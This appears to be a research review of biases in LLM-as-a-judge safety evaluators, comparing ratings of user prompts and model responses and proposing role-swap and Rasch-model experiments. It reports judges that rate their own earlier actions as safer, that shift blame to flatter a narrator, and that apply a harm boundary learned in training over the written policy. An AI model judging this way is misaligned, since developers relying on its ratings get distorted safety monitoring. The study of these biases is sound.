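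In *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, Farzi, Dietz and Carton (2026) changed the point of view instead of the author. They used arguments between Wikipedia editors that a majority of three crowd workers judged to have ended in a personal attack. In each version, they replaced one editor's username with "Me" in the transcript and answer options and changed nothing else. Three small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) and OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini then answered three questions. The table gives the average share of answers that matched the human annotation when the models could see the attack.

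| Question | No narrator | Attacker is "Me" | Another editor is "Me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the conversation end in a personal attack? | 75.8% | 75.0% | 76.3% |
| Who made the attack? | 78.5% | 72.0% | 78.5% |
| Whose behavior was more problematic? | 66.7% | 58.5% | 70.5% |

The narrator clearly affected whom the models blamed but barely changed whether they detected an attack. When the researchers hid the final message, blame fell further, from 48.2% without a narrator to 38.3% with the attacker as "Me".

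When the attack was visible, making the attacker the narrator reduced blame by 19.6 percentage points for Llama and 18.2 for Qwen, but by only 3.1 for Mistral and 2.1 for gpt-4.1-mini. An average over several judges can therefore be far from the result for any one of them.

Some of the apparent improvement when "Me" is an editor other than the attacker comes from the answer options. When only two people are arguing, a model that avoids blaming "Me" can only choose the attacker. On the question of who made the attack, the gain was 13.1 points with two speakers and had disappeared by six.

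Farzi and colleagues also report how often a correct answer became wrong when the attacker was the narrator. For blame, this happened in 26.8% of cases with the attack visible and 40.6% with it hidden. These figures probably overstate the effect. When models had to detect an attack they could not see, 17.1% of correct answers became wrong, yet the average share of correct answers hardly changed (29.7% and 29.9%). About as many wrong answers must have become correct, and many of the changes in both directions may have been random. Asking the same question twice without a narrator would have shown how often answers change at random.

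### What carries over to harm ratings

Neither experiment measured harm ratings for prompts and responses. Agreeing with a statement is different from judging it harmless. The label "Me" also differs from "user" because it suggests that the person asking the question took part in the argument, so a model may be flattering that person. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that models soften their responses similarly when they treat a story as the user's own instead of assessing its narrator. A safety judge usually reads a transcript for a developer, who is neither the user nor the assistant in it.

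The difference between questions may carry over to safety judges. Of the three tasks, detecting an attack is the closest to rating a text for harm, and it was the least affected by the change of speaker. Questions about a person's responsibility were more sensitive. The judge instructions from Vishnubhotla and colleagues include such a question for prompts, about the user's intent, but not for responses. An experiment that changed both the question and the speaker could not separate their effects. Every conversation in the study contained an attack, so the detection result also lacks a false flag rate.

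*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a role swap. Models rated code and other actions for correctness or risk, with the same action placed either in a user's message or in the model's own earlier turn. Models often rated an action as safer in their own turn, mainly when they had actually produced it. The effect was generally weaker for text from another source, and for fixed essays its direction varied between models.

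In that study the speaker is the judge itself, so the results could reflect leniency toward its own work rather than toward assistants in general. The findings still matter for designing a role swap, because naming the author in words had much less effect than placing the text in the model's own turn. Most safety judges read a labelled transcript inside their instructions. For these judges, the experiment should change the written label, since moving the text into a real assistant turn would test a different effect.

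### The missing experiment

The texts have to read naturally in either role. "Most people who say they are depressed just want attention" could come from a user or a chatbot, as could a passage of fiction or a set of instructions. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) explains that a model can infer a message's role from its style and meaning as well as from the markers around it. Some texts, such as short instructions, look like user messages, so a judge might treat them as prompts even when they are labeled as responses. Researchers could show people candidate texts without labels and keep those that people attribute to users and assistants about equally often.

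A comparison between roles should use identical wording in each role. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) changed "you" to "they" in news-site replies that few or no human raters had called toxic. The share that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged as toxic fell from 28.4% to 19.5%. Changing "they" to "you" in similar replies that had no "you" raised the share from 9.8% to 14.6%. Second-person wording had much less effect in conversations between people and chatbots, but such a small edit could still produce a false difference between roles.

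The surrounding conversation should also match in both versions. A response normally follows a prompt, and in tests of LlamaGuard, a harmful prompt made the judge more likely to flag the response. One solution is to begin each version with "Hello" from the other speaker, followed by the text. The judge then answers the same question about both versions, such as how much harm the final message could cause if someone acted on it.

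Several judges from different developers should rate every text both as a user prompt and as a model response, in separate sessions and more than once. The judges should not have written any of the texts. The set should include many safe and borderline texts, because harmful texts can reveal only missed harm, not false alarms.

Human raters should be tested with the same swap, since the speaker may affect their ratings too. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, participants rated the same behavior as less moral from an AI than from a human (53.1 versus 61.7 on average), but their ratings of how wrong or permissible it was did not differ significantly. Each rater should see a given text attributed to only one speaker, chosen at random, because a rater who saw both versions would notice the repetition. Another group should rate the texts with no speaker named.

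### Analysing the paired ratings

Suppose a judge rates 1,000 texts, each once as a prompt and once as a response. It flags 300 in both roles, 70 only as prompts, 30 only as responses, and 600 in neither role. The counts here and in the table below are invented.

McNemar's test sets aside the 900 texts with the same verdict in both roles and checks whether the other 100 split evenly:

χ² = (70 − 30)² / (70 + 30) = 16

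Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 6 times in 100,000. Random variation between runs will also change some verdicts, but it should do so equally in both directions, so the evidence is the imbalance rather than the total number of changes.

With each text as its own level of harm, the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is 70/30, or about 2.3. This gives a Δ of about −2.0 on the ETS scale, which is large. The overall flag rates are much closer, at 37% for prompts and 33% for responses, because most texts are clear enough to get the same verdict in either role.

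A single test on all the texts can't show whether a judge applies a higher threshold in one role or is worse at telling harmful texts from safe ones. To separate these explanations, the analyst can divide the texts into harmful and safe, using ratings from people who saw no speaker. Errors in these labels matter less than before, because each text stays in the same group in both roles. An invariant judge would show no imbalance even if many labels were wrong.

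| Texts flagged only as prompts / only as responses | 400 harmful texts | 600 safe texts | All texts | χ², all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 42 / 18 | 28 / 12 | 70 / 30 | 16 |
| Judge B | 50 / 20 | 20 / 50 | 70 / 70 | 0 |

Judge A has a higher threshold for flagging responses. The ratio is 2.3 among both harmful and safe texts, so a lower cut-off for responses could correct it. Judge B is worse at telling harmful texts from safe ones in responses, where it misses more harm and also flags more safe texts. These errors cancel out in the overall test, even though χ² is 12.9 within each group. Real results may not fit either pattern this neatly. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that the effect of moving a model from participant to observer in a debate depended on the argument's content, so it was not just a shift in the model's threshold for being persuaded.

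The human ratings help show whether a difference is justified. If people's verdicts split evenly between the roles while Judge A's split 70 to 30, the judge's verdicts shift with the role in a way that people's do not. If people's verdicts also split 70 to 30, the judge may be responding to a real difference in meaning. But this agreement doesn't prove that the difference is justified, because people and judges could share a prejudice about AI.

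For a stronger check, researchers can use a written policy to predict, before collecting any ratings, which texts should be rated differently when the speaker changes. "I have stopped taking my medication" may reveal a risk when a user writes it, but means little from a chatbot. "You should stop taking your medication" is more dangerous when a chatbot says it to a patient. If the difference in ratings is justified, it should appear in texts like these, in the predicted direction, and disappear where the speaker doesn't matter under the policy. Greater leniency toward chatbots on every kind of text would not fit this pattern.

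The experiment would need many texts near the judges' thresholds, because only changed verdicts count in McNemar's test. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* used the test to check whether an automated evaluator favored diagnoses from an AI or from humans. It found no sign of favoritism in 37 patients (p = 1.00), but few pairs were discordant, which limited the test's power. With only five changed verdicts, the exact p-value would be 0.0625 even if all five changed in the same direction.

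Comparing a judge with people takes even more data. Suppose a human panel's verdicts split 60 to 40, while Judge A's split 70 to 30. The difference between the two log odds ratios is 0.44, with a standard error of about 0.30 if the two sets of verdicts are independent. A thousand texts would be enough to show that the judge treats the roles differently, but not that it does so more than people do.

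The results would apply only to texts that suit both speakers. Many prompts are requests, which sound odd from an assistant, and many responses are long explanations that users seldom write. A judge could give the same verdicts under both speaker labels in this experiment and still miss more harm in real responses than in real prompts because of the responses' length or educational style.

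## Safety judges under changed policies, contexts and wording

A role swap keeps the judge's instructions the same for both speakers. In practice the instructions usually differ, because developers define harm separately for prompts and responses. Developers can remove an unwanted difference between roles by rewriting these definitions if judges apply the ones they are given, but rewriting will achieve much less if judges mostly apply a definition they learned in training. Several experiments provide evidence on this by keeping the text the same and changing the policy, the wording or the context.

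### Judges with a new definition of harm

In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested ten general models and three guard models as judges. Their largest new dataset has 779 prompts, each with a response, in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Annotators recorded the harm category and severity of every text, so the researchers could work out the correct label under any policy built from those categories. Their standard policy counts a text as unsafe if it is severe in at least one of five categories, such as self-harm or sexual content; neutral information is never severe.

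Removing this policy from the instructions changed average accuracy by no more than two percentage points. The judges evidently had a similar definition already, so their high accuracy under the standard policy is no evidence that they were using the written policy.

The researchers then wrote two policies that conflict with what most models learn. One made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. The other made any text on a listed topic unsafe, including a question about where to find self-harm resources. On the multilingual prompts, each policy should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5% of them on average.

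The judges had much less trouble with an arbitrary rule. When the policy defined only ball sports as unsafe, most judges correctly labelled more than 95% of a set of sports and non-sports texts. Some still applied their old definition to conventionally harmful prompts, all of which were safe under the sports policy. Anthropic's Claude models and Cohere's small Tiny Aya got 15% to 45% of their verdicts on these prompts wrong.

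Judges also changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the two conflicting policies when the labels were "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe" and the instructions didn't mention safety. Alloula and colleagues conclude that the judges understood the policies but were held back by a boundary learned in training. The neutral labels improved accuracy in eight of the ten reported comparisons, but in one they lowered it from 68.4% to 49.4%, no better than guessing.

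The appendix reports results for prompts and responses separately. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of safe texts that the judge does not flag. Like recall, it does not depend on the base rate. Judges received the prompt along with each response they rated. The second dataset, NovelPrompts, contains English slang and events from after July 2024.

| Policy | Multilingual prompts | Multilingual responses | NovelPrompts prompts | NovelPrompts responses |
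|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.2% | 72.6% | 66.4% | 65.7% |
| Self-harm safe, sexual content unsafe | 57.5% | 68.9% | 62.5% | 66.8% |
| Any mention unsafe | 54.1% | 68.4% | 63.4% | 62.1% |

In the multilingual data, the judges' scores fell by 10 to 13 points on prompts and about 4 on responses under the new policies. Judges could be more likely to apply their own definition of harm instead of the new policy when they rate prompts. But even if they ignored the policies equally in both roles, their accuracy would fall more on prompts if the policies changed more of the prompt labels. The paper does not report how many labels changed in each role. NovelPrompts shows no consistent difference between the roles.

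### The same policy in different words

A judge that follows its policy should also give the same verdicts when the policy is reworded without changing its meaning. This is the first of three principles that Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) use to test judges in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* The second is that verdicts should change in the expected direction when the policy becomes more lenient. The third is that any remaining instability should fall mainly on cases that people also find ambiguous.

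The judges read records of what AI agents did, so the results apply to prompts and responses only by analogy. Of the 500 records, 300 came from a benchmark in which each record has one human label under a strict standard and another under a lenient one. Half of these 300 were clear cases, in which the two labels agreed, and half were ambiguous.

A language model rewrote the policy by restructuring sentences, substituting synonyms or moving exceptions. For example, a ban on sharing private information "without verified authorization" became a clause that allows sharing with authorization, then forbids it otherwise. Three annotators compared the rewrites with the originals on six points: the force of each obligation, its scope, its exceptions, the burden of proof, the default decision and the implied level of acceptable risk. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three annotators found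 all six points unchanged. On the first attempt, 97% passed, and the model redid the rest until they passed.

Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when they receive identical input twice. Weng and colleagues therefore ran the original instructions three times and subtracted this background rate:

excess changes = changes after a rewrite − changes between identical runs

| Judge | Changes between identical runs | Excess, all equivalent rewrites | Excess, moved exceptions only | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
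|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Equivalent rewrites had a statistically significant effect on Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini. GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier-scale model of the five, showed no effect beyond its background rate. The ranking of judges also depends on the policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected of the four smaller judges under this policy and the most affected under a second one.

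In the results from Weng and colleagues, the lenient policy changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, while the largest excess for any one type of equivalent rewrite was 10.4%, for Gemini when the policy's sentences were restructured. These figures contradict their conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength". Still, an effect of a few percentage points matters when harm is rare. In the data from Mishra and colleagues, fewer than 4% of responses were harmful, so such an effect could rival the harm rate.

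Under the lenient policy, 515 of the 516 verdicts that changed across the five judges went from unsafe to safe. This score measures only the direction of change, so a judge that became less likely to flag anything would get a perfect score whether or not it changed the right verdicts. Judges appeared to follow instructions much less well for Alloula and colleagues, who used a harder test and checked each verdict against the label that the new policy required. Judges may therefore adjust their general strictness more readily than what they count as harmful.

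For the principle about ambiguity, Weng and colleagues calculate the share of each judge's changed verdicts that involved a clear case and an equivalent rewrite, which they call unreasonable changes. The share ranges from 18% for GPT-5.4-mini to 43% for DeepSeek. Half of the labelled cases were clear and three of the five types of rewrite were equivalent, so about 30% of changes would fall in this group if they were spread evenly. Random variation between runs would produce a share like GPT-5.6-sol's 31%, so that figure is weak evidence that the policy's wording affected that judge.

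Wording had larger effects in Zhang (2026), *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*. Zhang wrote 12 versions of a judge's instructions that all used the same definition of harm. In six versions, the judge had to check each claim in a response separately, and in the other six it had to give one overall verdict. Half the versions in each group also described the judge as an expert. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used every version to rate six models' responses to 400 harmful requests from HarmBench.

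The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation came from phrasing. Among versions of the judge's instructions with the same structure and the same description of the judge, the rate for one model still varied by up to 20.1 percentage points. No human labelled the responses, so it is unclear which version was most accurate.

Across the 12 versions, the rate of harmful responses varied by 39.6 points for copyright requests but by no more than 5.4 points for any other category. Copyright makes up only a quarter of the requests but accounts for about four fifths of this instability when each category's variation is weighted by its number of requests. Judges seem most sensitive to phrasing when the definition of harm is disputed.

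Instructions for rating user prompts and model responses often differ in much more than the words "user" and "assistant", so some of the gap between the two sets of ratings may come from phrasing. A researcher can check by writing several versions of each instruction and seeing whether ratings differ more between the two roles than between versions for the same role.

### What the judge knows about the user

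Alloula and colleagues also gave judges short notes explaining unfamiliar terms in the prompts. One note explains that "learn Chinese" is slang aimed at sports players who perform badly, implying that they may have to go and play in China. On NovelPrompts, such notes raised the average F1 score by 0.06. They had no consistent benefit on the multilingual prompts, whose regional terms most judges probably knew already. Irrelevant notes had little effect on accuracy in either dataset, so the judges evidently benefited from new facts about text they could not already interpret with confidence.

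Information about the user had a larger effect in *Safe for Whom?*, a study of health and financial advice by Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered ordinary questions based on Reddit posts. Health and finance professionals wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, illness and isolation. OpenAI's o3 then rated the same answers for safety from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), either for a generic user or for the person in a profile.

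| Average safety rating | Generic user | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health advice | 5.0 to 5.1 | 5.1 to 5.4 | 4.0 to 4.5 | 2.8 to 3.0 |
| Financial advice | 4.6 to 5.0 | 5.4 to 5.8 | 4.4 to 4.9 | 2.9 to 3.2 |

Each range covers the three models that gave the advice. In the paper's example, a user asks how to get in shape for a big event, and the answer recommends a moderate calorie deficit. That advice may suit a healthy 27-year-old runner but could endanger a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

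A fall in the rating for the second user is therefore not DIF, because the same words have different consequences for that user and the latent harm θ has changed. The judge's ratings rose for users with low vulnerability, so it did not simply mark answers down whenever it saw a profile. It is unknown whether a fall of two points is the right size, because Kempermann and colleagues did not compare the judge's ratings with those of human experts.

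In a second experiment, the user's question included one, three or five facts from the profile, so the models could adapt their advice. For highly vulnerable users, the ratings given with the full profile rose from about 3 to almost 4, but remained about a point below the ratings given without it.

Context of this kind makes it harder to compare how judges rate prompts and responses. The question about getting in shape is harmless whoever asks it, but the harm in the answer depends heavily on who receives it. A judge without a user profile must assume some typical user, which affects its rating of the answer far more than its rating of the question. Showing LlamaGuard the prompt made it more likely to flag responses, but a prompt contains only the facts that the user chose to mention.

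### Features found almost only in responses

Some features of a text affect its safety rating without changing how harmful it is. If these features are common in responses and rare in prompts, a judge will rate the two differently even if it ignores role.

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested how several such features affected 11 judges, all models from 2024 or earlier. The judges compared pairs of responses to 576 prompts on subjects such as misinformation and self-harm, and chose the safer one or a tie. In one test, each pair consisted of a response and a copy with a single feature added, so the correct answer was always a tie. In the other, which was closer to normal use, the researchers paired responses from two different models, added the feature to one model's responses and measured how much that model's win rate changed.

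| Added feature | Net preference for the altered copy, range across judges | Change in win rate against another model, range across judges |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | −49% to +97% | −8 to +15 points |
| Citation of a source | −48% to +2% | −8 to 0 points |
| Closing offer of more help | −17% to +10% | −1 to +2 points |
| Longer wording, same meaning | −25% to +8% | −2 to 0 points |

The figures for copies look alarming partly because the two texts differ only in the apology, so a judge with only a slight preference for apologies could choose the apologetic copy almost every time. The same preference changed far fewer verdicts when the responses differed in other ways. Neither test measures how much an apology would lower a severity rating, because the judges only compared responses.

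Extra length made little difference, contrary to a common belief about language models as judges. But the longer versions were only rewordings, and they do not reproduce the length gap in Microsoft's corpus, where the median response is about ten times as long as the median prompt.

Nine of the 11 judges preferred apologetic copies, so combining judges does not reliably remove the effect. The researchers chose one panel of three judges for their robustness and opposing preferences. It did better than the other panels but was still sensitive to apologies. Judges that agreed with human labels more often were not necessarily less affected by these features.

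The features of refusals change as developers retrain their models. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how 16 models respond to 200 harmful requests. In early 2024, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0% and 4%. Across all the models, 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason, 55% offered to help with something else and 39% provided a safer alternative.

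These are ways of answering a request, so users seldom write them. Some could raise a judge's rating. For example, a refusal that explains why an act is cruel or illegal has to name the act, and in Microsoft's study, GPT-5 often flagged safe responses because they contained harm-related words.

An invented example shows how such a feature produces DIF. Suppose a judge has a discrimination of 1.5 and a threshold of 1.0 in both roles, but a certain phrase lowers the log odds of a flag by 0.9. The phrase appears in 60% of responses and in no prompts. At θ = 1, the judge flags 50% of prompts, 50% of responses without the phrase and 29% of responses with it. Overall it flags 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 29% ≈ 37% of responses. The odds of a flag are about 1.7 times as high for prompts as for responses, which gives a Δ of −1.2 on the ETS scale, a moderate difference.

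A role swap would not detect this, because each text keeps its wording. Matching prompts and responses on human labels would reveal the difference but not its cause. To find the cause, an analyst would compare equally harmful responses with and without the phrase.

### Agreement on different criteria

Judges also agree with each other more on some questions than on others. Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked their six judges to assess each response on six criteria. The table shows the judges' agreement on English responses, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

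| Criterion | Regulated advice and automated decisions | Violence and other overt harms |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Is the response helpful? | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Is the response safe? | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Does the model explain its decision? | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Does it consider cultural cues? | 0.19 | 0.03 |

Agreement was highest where judges could see the answer in the text, as with refusals of violent requests. The figure of 0.40 for refusals in the advice category is hard to interpret because judges gave the same answer 99.8% of the time and almost none of those responses were refusals.

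Individual judges were also inconsistent when only the wording or language of a response changed. The researchers had a model reword each advice response ten times while keeping its facts and overall assessment. Alpha for a judge's safety verdicts across these versions ranged from 0.08 for Cohere's Command A to 0.65 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Command A's verdicts still matched 98% of the time because it gave almost every response the same verdict.

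In a manual check of English and Hindi texts, the researchers found that Gemini 2.5 Flash was better at detecting what a response contained than what it left out. It labeled one English response safe even though it lacked warnings, but labeled the Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked them. Omissions matter mainly in responses. For example, the guidelines from Inan and colleagues require responses to include links to health resources.

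The same study gives direct evidence that judges differ in how they label user prompts and model responses. In the advice category, Google's Gemma 3 27B labelled 28% of the queries unsafe and another 59% "dual-use", meaning they could serve good or bad purposes. Claude Haiku labelled only 13% unsafe and 14% dual-use. But Haiku labelled most of the responses to these queries unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice, while the other judges labelled most of them safe.

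Both judges read the same conversations, so a difference in harm between the queries and the responses cannot explain the reversal. At least one judge must apply a different standard to each role. The instructions define harm differently for queries and responses, but both judges received the same instructions and treated the two roles in opposite ways.

### Predictions for prompts and responses

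None of these studies changed a text's role while keeping everything else the same, so what follows is inference.

Giving a judge one definition of harm for both prompts and responses would probably remove only part of the difference in how it rates them. If a developer defines harm as the practical help a text supplies, a bare request for dangerous instructions should receive a low rating. But most judges have probably learned to treat such requests as harmful and would keep flagging them. The new definition is close to what judges already apply to responses, so their errors would mainly be overly strict ratings of prompts. Adding a few worked examples may not correct this either.

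Researchers can use neutral labels to test whether a learned idea of harm causes the difference between roles. If it does, the difference should shrink when the instructions ask for category 1 or 2 and never mention safety, but a difference caused by the length or style of responses should remain.

The difference probably also varies by subject. It should be most stable for overt violence, where judges agree well and phrasing matters little, and least stable for copyright, finance and other areas with disputed standards. An average over all subjects could hide this variation.

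Finally, changes in how models write could alter a judge's treatment of responses relative to prompts, even if the judge stays the same. A judge that associates apologies with safety would have been more lenient toward refusals from early 2024, which contained more apologies, than toward those from 2026. Researchers who track harm over several generations of models could mistake this change in style for a change in safety. To check for this, they could have the judge rerate a fixed set of old responses whenever it rates a new set, then compare its scores for old and new responses that people consider equally harmful.

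## Latent-variable models fitted to judges, human raters and safety tests

Most checks of a judge compare its ratings with human labels and treat those labels as the true amount of harm. A latent-variable model instead estimates both the quantity behind the ratings and each rater's tendencies. Studies have fitted such models to language-model judges, human raters and safety benchmarks, but none compares user prompts with model responses. They do show how much raters' standards vary and what study design could reveal a difference in how judges rate the two.

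### Rewordings as repeated measurements

Choi and colleagues fitted a graded response model to the ratings of seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each judge rated every text or image under four versions of its instructions: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. In the model, each version has its own discrimination and thresholds, but the latent quality θ of a text or image is the same under all four.

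The team first checked whether each judge was consistent with itself, using two measures. *Marginal reliability* is the share of the variance in estimated quality that is not estimation error:

ρ = Var(θ̂) / (Var(θ̂) + average error variance)

*Prompt consistency*, C_V, measures how much the variance of θ among texts with the same rating differs across the four versions of the instructions. For each version, the researchers average this variance over the rating levels. They then divide the standard deviation of the four averages by their mean. They look for a ρ of at least 0.7 and a C_V of at most 0.1.

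No judge met both standards on every criterion. C_V was mostly below 0.3 for ratings of text but ranged from 0.16 to 1.32 for ratings of images. More detailed definitions usually helped. When GPT-4o rated how natural a line of dialogue sounded, its C_V fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with detailed definitions, and to 0.01 when it also reasoned step by step. But step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o-mini's C_V on all five dialogue criteria.

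C_V can be zero even when a judge's leniency changes. Suppose θ follows a standard normal distribution and a very sharp judge flags every text above 0.3 under one wording (38% of texts) and every text above −0.3 under another (62%). The two cut-offs are symmetric about zero, so the average variance within ratings is the same under both wordings and C_V is zero. A low C_V is therefore weak evidence that a judge's threshold has not changed.

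For judges that pass the first stage, Choi and colleagues compare θ estimated from the judge with θ estimated from human ratings. One measure is the judge's gap in median θ between the highest-rated and lowest-rated texts, divided by the same gap for humans. This ratio was above 1 for almost every judge and criterion, and reached 4.40 for one judge of image quality. The other measure is the Wasserstein distance, or how far one distribution of θ would have to move to match the other.

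The researchers interpret a large distance, combined with a ratio near 1, as a sign that the judge is more lenient or stricter than people. That interpretation is doubtful because the model assumes that θ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, whoever gives the ratings. If a judge became uniformly more lenient, its thresholds would move, but its distribution of θ would hardly change. The distance also doesn't depend on which text has which θ. It was about as large for images as for text, even though the judges' ratings of images had almost no correlation with people's.

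Text role could take the place of rewording in this model, or be added to it:

P(Y_pgj ≥ k | θ_j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_pg(θ_j − β_pgk)))

Y is the rating of text j under wording p and role g. The difference between β for responses and β for prompts is the shift in the judge's threshold, and a difference in α is a change in its sharpness. The rewordings serve as a baseline, because a shift between roles means little if replacing five words with synonyms moves the thresholds just as far.

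This works only if the judge rates every text in both roles, as in the role swap described earlier, because θ_j has to be the same in both. Real prompts and responses are different texts, so the analyst again needs an anchor to put them on one scale. Fitting the model separately to each role would be worse, because it assumes an average θ of 0 for both sets of texts and so would erase any real difference in average harm.

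### Severity on a shared scale

Educational testers use the *many-facet Rasch model* to separate the strictness of examiners from the ability of pupils. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied it to language models that rate hate speech:

log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

Here p_k is the probability that rater j gives comment n the rating k on question i. θ_n is how hateful the comment is, δ_i is how hateful a comment has to be to score highly on that question, and τ_k is the threshold for moving up to rating k. α_j is the rater's *severity*. The name is confusing here because a severe rater calls fewer comments hateful, just as a severe examiner gives lower marks.

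The data come from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people rated 50,070 social media comments. They answered ten questions about each comment, ranging from whether it was respectful to whether it called for genocide. Its creators planned these questions as points along a single scale and used a Rasch model to check them. The resulting scale is the closest existing example of a measure of something like harm built from many human ratings.

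Sachdeva and Boudol fixed θ and δ at the values estimated from people, then estimated the severity of nine language models on 70 comments that each had more than 200 human annotations. All nine rated comments as hateful more readily than the median person did. Their severities ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. If a rater with a severity of 0 were equally likely to choose "agree" or the rating below it, GPT-5.4 would choose "agree" over that lower rating 54% of the time and Llama 78%. Across a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to rate comments as hateful less readily (r = 0.52).

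A judge's severity also depended on the question. When Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of model and question, 30 of the 90 terms were significant. Every model was unusually likely to answer yes to the general question of whether a comment was hate speech, while most were unusually unlikely to answer yes to specific questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide. About 88% of both people and models rated one comment about disabled people as calling for violence, but 75% of people and only 11% of models rated it as calling for genocide. The researchers suggest that models interpret the severe questions more literally. Asking a safety judge a broad question about prompts and a specific one about responses could therefore create a gap between their ratings, even if the judge treated text from users and models the same way.

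The order of the questions affected the ratings given by the four least capable of the nine models. Reversing the order lowered the odds of GPT-OSS 120B giving a rating one step higher by a factor of 1.84.

The same method could test whether a judge's severity differs between prompts and responses. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term β_jm for how much rater j's severity changes when a comment is about group m, such as women or Muslims. Of 126 such terms, 82 were significant. All nine models called comments about Muslims hateful more readily than their overall severity predicted, and most called comments about gay people hateful less readily than predicted. Replacing the target group with the text's role, prompt or response, would give an estimate of the change in severity for each judge.

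That estimate would miss differences in how well raters distinguish levels of harm. The Rasch model has no discrimination parameter, so it assumes that every rater does this equally well on every kind of text. In Microsoft's data, GPT-5 seemed to distinguish levels of harm less well in responses than in prompts. In a Rasch model, this difference would appear as poor fit or be blended into the severity term, where it could look like a simple shift in severity.

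Rasch analysis offers a useful check on the rating scale itself. When Sachdeva and Boudol estimated a scale from the language models' ratings alone, it ordered the comments much as the human scale did (a rank correlation of 0.92). But the thresholds for dehumanization, violence and genocide were out of order, so some middle ratings were never the most likely answer at any level of hatefulness. The models still agreed well with each other on the violence question (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76). Four-level harm scales need this check for both prompts and responses, particularly responses, which seldom fall in the middle levels.

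The texts that are hard for people to rate can also differ from those that are hard for automated judges. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted one Rasch model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 news summaries and another to the ratings of 17 small open language models. They then measured each summary's *residual hardness*, their term for how far its ratings differed from the corresponding Rasch model's predictions.

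The two groups' estimates of quality had a rank correlation of 0.37, but their residual hardness had a correlation of only 0.09. Limiting the comparison to three human experts and the seven largest models raised the first figure to 0.69 and left the second at 0.09. Noise probably explains some of the weak correlation, because each human figure averages over so few raters. The differences between criteria are less likely to be noise. Faithfulness to the article was hard to rate in 75% of cases for the models and 51% for people, while coherence was hard to rate in 35% of cases for the models and 57% for people.

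Cong and colleagues cannot tell whether the models were stricter than people, because they fitted the two groups separately and set the average severity in each to zero, which removed any overall difference between them.

### Severity that moves with the version and the material

*Judging the Judges*, a 2026 Rasch analysis of writing assessment, found that a language model matched a human expert in overall severity. A much larger audit, Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), found wide differences. Sunkavalli had 12 models score 977 Brazilian school essays three times each, and most of the same models score 1,400 American ones. He registered his hypotheses before collecting the data.

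On the Brazilian scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge's average score was 30 points above the human reference, and the most severe judge's was 189 points below it. Yet all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. On the American essays, the spread between the judges' averages was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

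Severity also changed whenever a developer released a new version.

| Change of judge | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and they went in both directions, even within the Claude Sonnet family. Agreement with human scores also changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that severity would shift and agreement would not. If a safety team rated its prompts before such an update and its responses afterward, the shift would look like a change in harm.

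Rescoring 20 essays with both versions was enough to reliably detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest took about 100 essays. A safety team that monitors a judge this way should include both prompts and responses in its fixed set, since an update could change how the judge scores one but not the other.

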